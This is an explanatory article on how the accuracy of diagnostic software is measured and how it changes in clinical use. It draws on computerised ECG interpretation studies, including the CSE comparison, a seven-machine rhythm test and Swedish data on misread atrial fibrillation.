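# Diagnostic software in long use, and what it shows about measuring AI reliability over time

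## How a diagnostic tool's accuracy is measured, and why it can differ in use

Diagnostic software takes a measurement or an image of a patient and reports what disease it may show. Computers have read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, since the 1960s. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious places on mammograms for a radiologist to judge, received approval in the United States in 1998. Newer programs look for polyps during a colonoscopy, warn hospital staff about sepsis, or answer medical questions in ordinary language. Makers usually test such a tool on a collection of past cases with established answers. If it passes, doctors may use it for decades on patients outside that collection.

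The test result on file records test accuracy, meaning performance measured on collected cases before or outside routine use. It can't establish field performance, which is performance in routine use and includes what people do with the tool's output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledged this gap in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). It wrote that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

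### The basic measures

Suppose a program reads mammograms and either flags a woman for further tests or clears her. Its sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. Neither number means much alone, because each is easy to raise by letting the other fall. A program that flagged every woman would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

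A woman who has been flagged wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged women who really have cancer. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who are flagged. People easily confuse the two. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that comes back positive in about 86% of patients who have the disease. That figure is the test's sensitivity, so it doesn't show that a patient with a positive result almost certainly has cancer.

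Many programs produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity). Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define the area as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUC of 0.90, a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it 90 times out of 100, on average.

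That makes the AUC useful for comparing two programs, but much less useful for predicting how one will perform in a clinic, which has to use a single cut-off. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of detection software in radiology, therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as well. Those figures should come from the clinician's explicit decision whether to call the patient back.

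All of these measures compare a program's answers with a reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting accuracy studies (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It reserves the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors, which is rarely available. For a mammogram, the reference standard might be a biopsy, or a cancer diagnosis within the next year. For an electrocardiogram, it might be the opinion of a panel of cardiologists. Panels make mistakes, and when a panel is wrong, a program's correct answer is counted as an error.

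### One tool, two groups of women

Suppose the mammogram program has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%. Its maker tests it on 1,000 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. A clinic then uses it for routine screening of 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer.

| | Test set | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 500 | 5 |
| Cancers flagged | 425 | about 4 |
| Cancers missed | 75 | about 1 |
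| False alarms | 40 | about 80 |
| Positive predictive value | about 91% | about 5% |

In the test set, 425 of the 465 flags are real. In the clinic, about 4 of 84 are. Nothing about the program has changed between the two columns, and sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The difference comes from prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

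Odds give the same result more quickly. A woman with cancer is about 10.6 times as likely to be flagged as a woman without it (0.85 ÷ 0.08), so a flag multiplies a woman's odds of having cancer by about 10.6. In the test set, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 10.6 to 1. In the clinic, they start at 1 to 199, and a flag raises them to roughly 1 to 19.

A tool with a predictive value of 5% can still be useful. The women it flags have ten times the risk they had before the test, and fewer than one in a thousand of the women it clears has cancer. Whether that justifies alarming 80 women depends on how burdensome the follow-up is for them. The percentage of correct answers doesn't help settle this. It is 92% here, but a program that cleared every woman without checking would score 99.5% and find no cancers.

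An enriched test set, in which the condition is far more common than in practice, reduces the number of cases a maker has to collect. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a maker who wants 100 cancers needs about 20,000 screening mammograms, but only a few hundred if the set is enriched. FDA accepts enrichment for this reason in its guidance, but warns that predictive values from an enriched set are biased and that correcting them requires a separate estimate of prevalence. It also warns that enrichment can distort the other measures when human readers take part, because readers who notice that half the cases are cancers may start to read differently.

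### When the cases or the answers change

The worked example varied only the prevalence, but in real use sensitivity and specificity change too. A tool's performance in use can differ from its test accuracy because of a different mix of cases, a weaker or different reference standard, how the user responds to the tool, or drift.

A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of cases. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that these measures "are not fixed test properties". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer, describes them as "generally considered stable for a given test". The primer is right about the arithmetic, since prevalence appears in neither definition, but a group with less disease usually differs in other ways too. Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test makes most of its errors on people near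 the dividing line, so the same test will look less accurate in a group with many borderline people. A program that has performed well on large, obvious tumours from a cancer hospital may do less well on the tiny ones that turn up in screening.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms. One report compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and gives 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. A second report, on the general population, gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, so a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures, but only 50% using the second's. A doctor who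 relies on the hospital figures will therefore be too confident, even after correcting for prevalence. External validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from places or periods not used to build it, can expose such problems if the new patients resemble those the tool will be used on.

The reference standard tends to weaken once a tool is in use. In the test set, someone established the true diagnosis for every case, but in a clinic, only the women the program flags have biopsies. In the screening example, the program flags 4 of the 5 cancers, and the missed one is found a year later at another hospital. If the clinic counts only the cancers it confirmed itself, it will record a sensitivity of 4 out of 4. This is verification bias, which FDA's guidance lists among the sources of bias in reader studies.

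Measured accuracy can also change because the reference standard is different. Suppose 100 women are diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening, and the program had flagged 85 of them. Extending the follow-up to two years adds 20 more women, only 5 of whom the program had flagged. Sensitivity drops from 85% to 75%, even though the images and the program's output haven't changed.

### The person using the tool

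Most diagnostic software advises a person, and the patient's outcome depends on what that person does next. In a hypothetical example, three clinics run the same program on identical groups of 1,000 women. In each group, the program flags 4 cancers, misses 1 and raises 80 false alarms.

In the first clinic, the radiologist reads every mammogram before looking at the program's marks. She finds the cancer the program missed, notices one she had overlooked when she checks the marks, and dismisses 70 of the 80 false alarms. The clinic finds 5 cancers and calls back 10 healthy women. The second clinic calls back everyone the program flags and nobody else, so it finds 4 cancers and calls back 80 healthy women. It is the only one of the three whose results resemble the maker's figures. In the third clinic, the radiologist got tired of false marks months ago and no longer looks at the marks, so her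 results are the same as they would be without the software.

Makers can measure part of this before release with a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with and without the tool. In one common design, each reader sees every case both ways. FDA's guidance recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. The design can't reproduce the setting of clinical use. Readers know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers, which may change how they read, and a few sessions are probably too short for the habits of the second and third clinics to form.

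Three terms describe what people do with a tool over time.

Clinicians usually overread computer-read electrocardiograms, meaning they check the program's interpretation and correct any errors they find. If a program misreads 10 traces in 100, and the doctor corrects 8 of them but wrongly changes one that was right, 3 wrong readings reach the patients' records. Accuracy in use is then 97%, compared with 90% for the program alone, and the gain depends entirely on the doctor catching mistakes.

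Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence that it is wrong, reduces that gain. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when a doctor starts treatment for a heart attack that the printout reports but the trace does not show. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been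 reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. This makes overreading harder to rely on, because a better program gives its overreaders less reason to stay alert.

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after working with a tool. Unlike automation bias, which causes errors while the software is running, deskilling may go unnoticed until the software is off. Suppose a doctor finds 80 of 100 polyps unaided. After a year with a detection program, she finds 90 with its help but only 70 when it breaks down. The clinic's records for the year show only improvement. Only a test without the program would reveal the loss, but comparing her aided and unaided results at that point would overstate what the program adds, because the difference would be 20 polyps instead of the original 10.

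### Drift

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because patients, equipment, practice or software have changed. Usage varies, and FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines the narrower term "data drift" as a change in the data that a deployed model receives. The glossary also describes a locked model as one that always gives the same output for the same input. A locked model can still drift, because locking it does not stop patients, equipment or practice from changing.

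Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the view of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. They sort drift into three types, according to what has changed. The inputs may change, as when a clinic buys a new scanner. The outcome may become more or less common, as when an epidemic arrives. The link between inputs and the right answer may also change. If doctors lower the blood-sugar level at which they diagnose diabetes, clearing a patient whose blood sugar falls between the new level and the old one becomes an error, though it was correct before.

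A tool's scores can drift without changing its AUC. Say a scanner update brightens every image and adds 5 points to every woman's score. The ranking of the women stays the same, so the AUC does too. But the cut-off hasn't moved, so false alarms may double from 80 to 160 per 1,000 women. People notice a sudden jump like that, but Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) point out in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that a gradual decline may escape attention without continuous monitoring. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift might take five to ten years to unfold.

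Noticing a change is also easier than explaining it. Suppose the screening clinic finds that its positive predictive value has fallen from 5% to 3%. The scanner may be at fault, or the radiologists may have stopped dismissing false alarms. Or the clinic may have begun inviting younger women, of whom 3 in 1,000 have cancer, compared with 5 in 1,000 before. That alone would lower the figure to 3%, even if sensitivity stayed at 85% and specificity at 92%. Several causes often act together, and Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an open problem to work out how much each contributes.

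## Electrocardiogram programs tested on reference collections

A standard resting electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity for about ten seconds through ten electrodes on the limbs and chest. It produces twelve traces, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. In a normal beat, a small bump called the P wave appears as the heart's upper chambers activate. A tall spike, the QRS complex, appears as the lower chambers activate, and the broader T wave appears as they recover electrically. Doctors look at the shape, height and timing of these waves. Irregularly spaced beats without P waves, for example, point to atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke.

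### How a program reads an ECG

*Expert Knowledge for Computerized ECG Interpretation* (Kors, 1992) divides an ECG program into a measurement part and an interpretation part. The measurement part samples the voltage, often 500 times a second, removes interference, finds the waves and marks where each begins and ends. Many programs then merge the beats into one typical beat and measure the heights and durations of its waves. *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* describes this approach in the University of Glasgow's program and GE Healthcare's Marquette 12SL, two commercial programs that run on millions of machines.

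The interpretation part turns these measurements into a diagnosis. In most older programs it is a decision tree that follows a cardiologist's reasoning. One step might check whether the spike in a particular lead exceeds 1.5 millivolts, and the answer determines the next check. Each branch ends in a statement for the printout, such as "inferior infarct, possibly acute". Other developers used statistics instead. They took a large set of ECGs with known diagnoses and calculated which combinations of measurements best distinguished one diagnosis from another.

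Errors in measurement carry over into the diagnosis. A program that misses faint P waves may report atrial fibrillation in a patient with a normal rhythm. In *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, a review for health authorities in Alberta, Canada, Corabian (2002) lists missed P waves as the most frequent reason programs fail on rhythm disorders.

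### From the computer room to the bedside

*Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history co-written by Peter Macfarlane, who worked on the Glasgow program, dates the first attempt at computer interpretation to 1957. That year the cardiologist Hubert Pipberger, at the Veterans Administration Hospital in Washington, DC, began work on a program that gave each diagnosis a probability. In 1959 Cesar Caceres and his team, at a government laboratory in the same city, started a program based instead on the criteria that cardiologists already used.

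In the early 1970s, staff at Glasgow Royal Infirmary wheeled recording units to the wards on trolleys, then played the tapes into a small computer, which took about a minute to analyse each ECG. Microprocessors later allowed the program to run in the recording machine. The first of these machines were about the size of a washing machine, and doctors might wait one to three minutes for a printout. By 1992, according to Kors, inexpensive portable machines could give a reading almost at once.

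Early evaluations were small and used different measures. At a hospital in Uppsala, experienced readers essentially agreed with a program on 83.5% of 493 ECGs (Landelius and Nordgren, 1979, *Evaluation of a Computer Programme for Interpretation of 12-lead Electrocardiograms*). Jim Bailey and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health devised a test that didn't require knowing the correct reading. According to *Automated ECG Interpretation*, they split each recording into its odd and even samples, which gave two almost identical ECGs of the same heartbeats. One program gave similar readings for both ECGs in only 49.8% of the pairs, and another did so in 79.7%.

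### The CSE comparison

A program's readings can be consistent and agree with doctors' readings but still be wrong, since doctors make mistakes too. A European project called Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography (CSE) therefore collected ECGs from 1,220 people whose heart condition doctors had established without using the ECG. A board of three cardiologists checked the clinical information in every case. That evidence wasn't always strong: for a thickened left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, it might be a history of high blood pressure and a heart that looked wide on an X-ray.

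In *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on these ECGs. The ECGs came from 382 controls without heart disease, 291 patients with hypertrophy (thickening of the heart muscle) in one or both ventricles, and 547 patients who had had a myocardial infarction (death of heart muscle after a blocked artery). Of those 547, 31 also had hypertrophy. Both groups of readers received only each person's age and sex along with the ECG. The table gives each group's median sensitivity.

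| Disorder | Programs | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Anterior infarction (front of the heart) | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Inferior infarction (underside of the heart) | 58.8% | 71.7% |

The cardiologists did better on all four disorders, but they missed more than half of the cases of right ventricular hypertrophy, partly because a diseased heart can produce a normal ECG. If a patient with hypertrophy has a normal-looking ECG, a program and a cardiologist may both call it normal, and both will be wrong about the patient. If the reference standard were cardiologists' opinion, the program's answer would count as correct.

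Willems and colleagues also give two overall comparisons of the programs with the cardiologists. In the first, the programs classified a median of 91.3% of ECGs correctly, against 96.0% for the cardiologists. In the second, "total accuracy" was 69.7% for the programs and 76.3% for the cardiologists. The first comparison almost certainly covers only the 382 controls, which makes it a measure of specificity, while the second covers all 1,220 people. Corabian reports that individual programs confirmed that the heart was normal in 86.3% to 97.1% of controls, and individual cardiologists did so in 92.7% to 97.6%. The medians in the first comparison fall within these ranges.

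A program that matched both medians would correctly classify about 349 of the 382 controls and about 850 people overall. That leaves about 501 correct answers among the 838 people with disease, or 60%. The same calculation for the cardiologists gives about 67%. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different programs or different cardiologists, but they show how much overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases. The same program, reading ECGs no better, would be correct about 88% of the time in a clinic where nine in ten patients had healthy hearts.

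Accuracy also varied widely between programs, which the medians do not show. The best programs nearly matched the most accurate cardiologists. Corabian reports that the two statistical programs had a median total accuracy of 76.6%, about the same as the cardiologists, compared with 69.3% for the seven that used decision rules. The choice of reference standard probably contributed to this difference. *Automated ECG Interpretation* reports that statistical programs came closer to the clinical diagnoses, while programs with conventional rules came closer to the cardiologists' consensus. A buyer looking for the most accurate program would therefore have had to choose a reference standard first.

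Cardiologists were also an inconsistent standard. When they reread 125 of the ECGs, their diagnoses matched their earlier ones in only 77% to 90% of cases, depending on the cardiologist.

### What the collection left out

The strict reference standard limited what the collection could test. Doctors can confirm an infarction or hypertrophy by other means, such as an operation or an autopsy, but they diagnose rhythm disorders and faults in electrical conduction through the heart from the ECG itself, so there is usually no independent evidence to check a program against. CSE did not assess statements about rhythm or conduction, and it excluded ECGs with major conduction defects or poor recording quality. Its infarctions were old, so it couldn't test whether a program would recognise a heart attack in progress. Yet a doctor in an emergency department mainly wants to know whether the patient is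 having a heart attack or has a dangerous rhythm.

Corabian lists other weaknesses. The people in the collection were all white adults, with a mean age of 52, and most had only one disease. They weren't selected at random. The cardiologists knew what kinds of cases the collection contained, and program designers could have introduced bias when they translated their programs' statements into the study's common codes.

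*Automated ECG Interpretation* reported in 2021 that companies submitting performance data still very often relied on the collection, and that a planned international standard would keep it. *4.3 CSE introduction*, a section of one maker's manual, describes the same 1,220 cases. The cases remain useful because few collections have diagnoses that are independent of the ECG, but a good score on them doesn't show how a machine will perform on the rest of a hospital's patients.

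### Seven machines on ECGs from practice

De Bie, Martignani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs in identifying arrhythmia*, found no other study from the previous 25 years that directly compared programs on the market. Manufacturers tested their own programs on their own ECGs, so the results weren't comparable, and they didn't release the programs for comparisons on stored recordings. The team therefore converted stored ECGs back into voltages and fed them into seven manufacturers' machines, as if a patient were connected. They ran each recording through each machine three times.

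The recordings came from consecutive adults and children at eight hospitals and acute-care centres in the United States, Italy and Australia. For the rhythm test, the team added ECGs that one program had already flagged as possible heart attacks, from a European ambulance service and a university hospital, for a total of 2,123 recordings. When all seven machines gave the same rhythm, the team accepted it. Cardiologists had first checked 282 of these recordings and confirmed the machines' answer in every one. An experienced cardiologist read the 346 recordings on which the machines did not all agree, without seeing the machines' statements.

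In the table, the false-positive rate is one minus specificity, and the false-negative rate is one minus sensitivity. Each range runs from the best machine to the worst.

| Finding | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal rhythm | 2.1–5.5% | 7.5–12.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.7–4.4% | 2.7–9.9% |
| Other abnormal rhythms | 1.5–3.0% | 30.5–55.9% |

Small differences in these rates matter when most patients don't have the disorder. Of the 2,123 recordings, 1,940 showed neither atrial fibrillation nor atrial flutter, a related rhythm. The best machine would wrongly report one of these rhythms in about 14 of those 1,940 recordings, and the worst in about 85. If a hospital replaced one machine with the other, its number of false reports could change sixfold even if its patients stayed the same. The figures for other abnormal rhythms are less certain,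 because only 59 recordings had one.

The team also tested how well the machines flagged acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart muscle suddenly drops. Many machines print a "critical" warning when they detect signs of it. The reference standard was the majority opinion of three cardiologists on whether a technician should fetch a doctor immediately, so the test measured whether the machines agreed with the cardiologists on urgency, not whether the patient had the syndrome.

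Across 1,954 recordings, the machine that flagged the most flagged about 2.5 times as many as the one that flagged the fewest. Every machine missed more than half of the recordings that the cardiologists wanted a doctor to see promptly. False alarms were rare, at no more than 1.6%, so the cut-offs seem to have been set to limit alarms more than misses. The real miss rates were probably higher, because the cardiologists did not routinely review recordings that no machine had flagged. When they reviewed 53 recordings that had related warnings but no critical flag, they wanted prompt attention for 18.

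The cardiologists also disagreed with one another. One would have called for prompt review about twice as often as another, and the most and least cautious of the three worked in the same department. A majority vote reduces the effect of these differences, but a different panel could still have given the machines noticeably different scores.

De Bie worked for Mortara Instrument, which made one of the seven machines, and confirmed the rhythm readings in the disputed cases. The results identify the machines only by letter, so readers can't see how Mortara's product did and hospitals can't use the results to choose a machine. The main findings don't favour any named company and are unflattering to the industry as a whole.

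These results don't show whether programs have improved or declined since 1991, because the two studies tested different programs on different patients. CSE tested old infarctions and hypertrophy against independent diagnoses, while De Bie and colleagues tested rhythms and urgent cases against cardiologists' opinions.

### What deep-learning readers are tested against

Newer programs use deep learning. Developers train a neural network on many ECGs labeled with diagnoses, and the network learns which patterns go with which diagnosis without anyone writing the rules. Doctors still have to supply the correct diagnoses for testing most of these programs.

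In *CODE-II* (2025), Abreu, Paixão and colleagues trained a network on 2.7 million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service, using 66 diagnostic categories. They tested it on 8,475 ECGs that several cardiologists had read. The cardiologists agreed completely on 74.4% of these, and a majority decided the rest. The network's average AUC across the categories was 0.978 (1 is perfect), but at the cut-offs the team chose, its average sensitivity was 56% and its average positive predictive value was 52%. These averages weight rare and common disorders equally, and the network did worst on the rare ones. The test ECGs came from the same telehealth service as the training data, so the results can't show how the network would perform elsewhere.

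In *Validation of an automated artificial intelligence system for 12-lead ECG interpretation*, Herman, Demolder and colleagues (2024) tested a system from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, where several of them worked. Two cardiologists read each test ECG, and the team removed those on which the cardiologists disagreed. This made the reference readings more trustworthy but removed many of the hardest cases, where a program is most likely to be wrong. On the 1,946 test ECGs that also had readings from GE's program, the new system did better on 13 of 20 findings and no worse on the others. Those ECGs came from the hospital that had supplied the training data, and the GE program was the 2005 version.

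The test set was also heavily enriched with positive cases. For ST-elevation heart attacks, 162 of the 392 test ECGs were positive, and the system had a sensitivity of 99.4%, a specificity of 92.6% and a positive predictive value of 90.4%. If 1 ECG in 100 were positive, as might happen in a clinic, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 12%.

Other researchers have since tested the company's smartphone app, PMcardio. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation*, a study in primary care, noted that the app's inventors and the company had done the earlier performance testing. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* used a much harder set of ECGs, which had puzzled emergency doctors at a Swiss hospital. It compared the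 app with three cardiologists on patients whose final diagnosis was known.

Results vary widely between programs and groups of patients. *The Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Applied to 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, a review of 24 studies on acute coronary syndrome, found sensitivities from 68% to 98% and specificities from 41% to 98%. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* covered 681 people with an abnormally thick heart muscle. The AI system reported no abnormal ECG diagnosis for 82.2% of them, although human readers found inverted T waves, a common sign of disease, in 74%.

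*Automated ECG Interpretation* argues that a network trained on cardiologists' readings inherently can't do better than cardiologists at a complete reading of a 12-lead ECG, though it acknowledges that others disagree. A network does give the same answer to the same recording every time, and it can beat less specialised readers. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* compared a network with 167 technicians on 14,606 recordings from portable monitors, which lasted two weeks on average. Panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the events that the network or the technicians had found. The network's sensitivity for critical rhythm disorders was 98.6%, against 80.3% for the technicians, though it raised more false alarms. Disorders that both had missed were not in the sample, so they did not lower either figure.

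Some networks look for disease that doctors can't reliably see on an ECG, and for these, developers have gone back to using evidence independent of the ECG. The target is often weak pumping by the left ventricle, which doctors can measure with a heart scan. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reports a test on 4,092 patients from three sites not used in development. About 8.7% of them had weak pumping, so the test set wasn't heavily enriched. Each site belonged to a health system that had also supplied training data, which makes this a weaker test than one in an unrelated hospital.

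*Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram Models for Detection of Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Croon, Boonstra and colleagues, February 2026) compared different groups' networks on the same patients. The researchers found 51 published models for this task and asked the developers to share them, but only four groups did. On 1,203 patients who had had a heart MRI, the shared models' AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. The models performed well on unfamiliar patients, but developers who were confident in their models may have been more willing to share them.

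Croon and colleagues call their comparison the first of its kind, which suggests that such testing is far from routine. Commercial programs are also hard to compare. *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* includes measurements from both the Glasgow and GE programs, but usage restrictions meant that it could publish diagnostic statements only from GE's. In 2003, an international standard for ECG machines included methods for testing rhythm readings. De Bie and colleagues point out that its 2011 replacement dropped the specific methods for testing interpretations and named no collection of ECGs to use.

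Manufacturers have been more willing to compare measurements than diagnoses. In 2012 representatives of four programs met in Alabama, ran their software on the same ECGs and gave the results to a statistician on the spot. The programs' measurements differed. A later comparison covered seven programs. *Inter-System Agreement on P-Wave Measures Across Four Automated ECG Interpretation Algorithms* (Gjika, Sbrollini and colleagues, 2026) compared four commercial programs on 140 ECGs, most with unusual P waves. On average, all four measured the P wave as 8 to 14 milliseconds shorter than human experts did. The paper did not compare the programs' diagnoses.

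## Electrocardiogram programs in clinics, and how doctors use their readings

The CSE project and De Bie and colleagues only compared machines' printed readings with a correct answer. In a clinic, the printout goes to a doctor, who may correct, accept or ignore it.

False reports of atrial fibrillation are useful for tracing how a program's misreading affects patients, because the diagnosis often leads to a particular treatment. Doctors give many people with this heart rhythm anticoagulants, drugs that make blood less likely to clot, to lower their risk of stroke. The drugs can also cause serious bleeding, and a patient who never had the rhythm runs that risk for no benefit.

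### From a wrong printout to a prescription

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied computer reports of these two conditions from all 31 primary care centres in Kronoberg, a region of about 200,000 people in southern Sweden. Every centre used the Glasgow program. In the first half of 2016 the centres recorded 15,799 ECGs, and the program reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 patients. Two experienced readers checked one ECG from each of these patients. A third reader, a specialist in rhythm disorders, checked the ECGs that the program seemed to have misread, and the three agreed on a diagnosis.

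The program was wrong about 89 of the 988 patients, which gives a positive predictive value of 91%. It did much worse on flutter, where 27 of 80 reports were wrong, than on fibrillation, where 62 of 908 were. In about half of the errors, extra beats had made the rhythm irregular. One patient had moved their left leg, and the program counted the resulting ripples as flutter waves.

The medical records included the doctor's reading for 77 of the 89 patients. Doctors corrected the program's error in 41 cases and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of a rhythm they did not have. Doctors also sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm.

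None of the twelve had a major bleed, according to their records, but this is weak reassurance because a group that small would most likely have none in a year anyway. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of about 3 to 4 major bleeds a year per 100 people on these drugs. Five of the twelve later got the right diagnosis, some of them from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment. The researchers report no such correction for the other seven, and they warn that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient once it is in the notes.

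Half of the patients whose electrocardiograms were misread had come for a routine visit, such as a blood pressure or diabetes check, and only 3% because of palpitations. For many of these patients, the printout was probably the first hint of a rhythm problem, so the doctor had little other evidence to weigh it against.

If doctors treated the 12 unrecorded cases like the others, they failed to catch about 42 of the 89 errors. Among the reports they did not reject, the share that was wrong would then have fallen from 9% to between 4% and 5%. This assumes that doctors never rejected a correct report, which the study did not examine. The study also did not look for patients whose atrial fibrillation the program had missed.

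### Why hospital doctors corrected more errors

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues had earlier checked 2,298 ECGs on which a program reported atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 hospital patients. The program was wrong on 442 of the ECGs (19%), from 382 patients. The doctor who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the error for 92 of these patients (24%), about half the Swedish figure of 47%. In a later hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues, summarised by Lindow and colleagues, doctors left only 15% of errors uncorrected.

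The obvious explanation is skill, since family doctors have to know something about every part of medicine, and Lindow and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect expert ECG reading from them. In nine of the Swedish cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the program every time. But doctors who ask for help probably already doubt the printout, so these nine cases may not be typical. Hospital doctors also have more ways to check a reading. They can usually repeat the ECG or look at a heart monitor, and a cardiologist may be in the same building.

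Some of the gap may come from how the two teams counted. Bogun and colleagues report unnecessary tests in 90 patients, almost as many as had an uncorrected error. If the team identified uncorrected errors mainly by their consequences, it would have missed errors that a doctor accepted but did not act on. The Swedish team counted an error as accepted if the doctor's written reading repeated it, whether or not it had consequences.

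The two studies differ much less in how often a wrong reading led to wrong treatment. In the hospital study, 39 of the 382 misread patients (10%) received inappropriate drugs. In the Swedish study, 12 of 89 (13%) received anticoagulants they did not need. The comparison is rough because the hospital figure also includes drugs to control the rhythm and the Swedish figure is based on only 12 people. Still, a correction rate alone is a poor guide to how many patients a program's errors harm.

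### How a reading changes the reader's mind

Medical records can't show what a doctor would have concluded without the printout. Tsai and colleagues (2003) tested this in a randomised trial, which Lindow and colleagues describe. Internal medicine residents (doctors still in specialist training) read two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group had the computer's readings for the first set only, and the other for the second set only. For each ECG, some residents therefore saw the computer's reading and others didn't, and nobody read the same ECG twice. Two cardiologists decided whether the computer was right.

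| Computer's reading | Residents correct without it | Residents correct with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 68% | +15 points |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% | −9 points |

Whether the computer helps on average depends on how often it is right. If p is the share of ECGs that it reads correctly, the average change in the residents' accuracy, in percentage points, is

15p − 9(1 − p) = 24p − 9

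This is zero when p is 9 ÷ 24, or 37.5%. On these figures, a program that is right more than 37.5% of the time improves residents' average accuracy, even if most of its readings are wrong.

A program can raise doctors' overall accuracy while making them less accurate on the ECGs it misreads. Suppose residents read 1,000 ECGs and the program is right about 900 of them. Without it, they would read 477 of those 900 and 57 of the other 100 correctly, or 534 in total. With it, they would read 612 and 48 correctly, or 660 in total. They would get 135 more right where the program is right and 9 fewer where it is wrong. A hospital that looked only at the total would see a gain of 126 and have no reason to check for the loss.

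The patients with the 9 lost readings get no benefit from the 135 gained. They are not a random sample, because programs tend to fail on particular kinds of ECG, such as those with extra beats or a pacemaker. Patients with such ECGs could do worse with the program year after year while the hospital's average rose.

The 37.5% figure also depends on all mistakes being equally serious. If losing a correct reading did five times as much harm as gaining one did good, the program would have to be right 75% of the time to break even. The figure also depends on residents responding in the same way to any program. They might check a very reliable one less carefully, and then their accuracy would fall by more than 9 points on the rare occasions when it was wrong.

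Even when the trial showed residents a correct computer reading, they gave a wrong answer 32% of the time. When the computer's reading was wrong, they still got 48% of the ECGs right. Their independent judgement therefore corrected some of the program's errors and introduced new ones. If the cardiologists marked the residents and the computer by the same standard, residents who simply copied the printout would have scored better than these residents did whenever the program was right more than 60% of the time.

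Hillson and colleagues (1995, also summarised by Lindow and colleagues) gave primary care doctors simulated cases. The computer's readings made the doctors more accurate and cut their reading time by 25%. But the computer got the rhythm wrong on two of the ECGs. Only 24% of the doctors corrected one error, and only 10% corrected the other. The correction rate in Kronoberg was higher, at 53%. Two ECGs are too few to establish a typical rate, and doctors have more reason to check the computer's reading when the patient is real.

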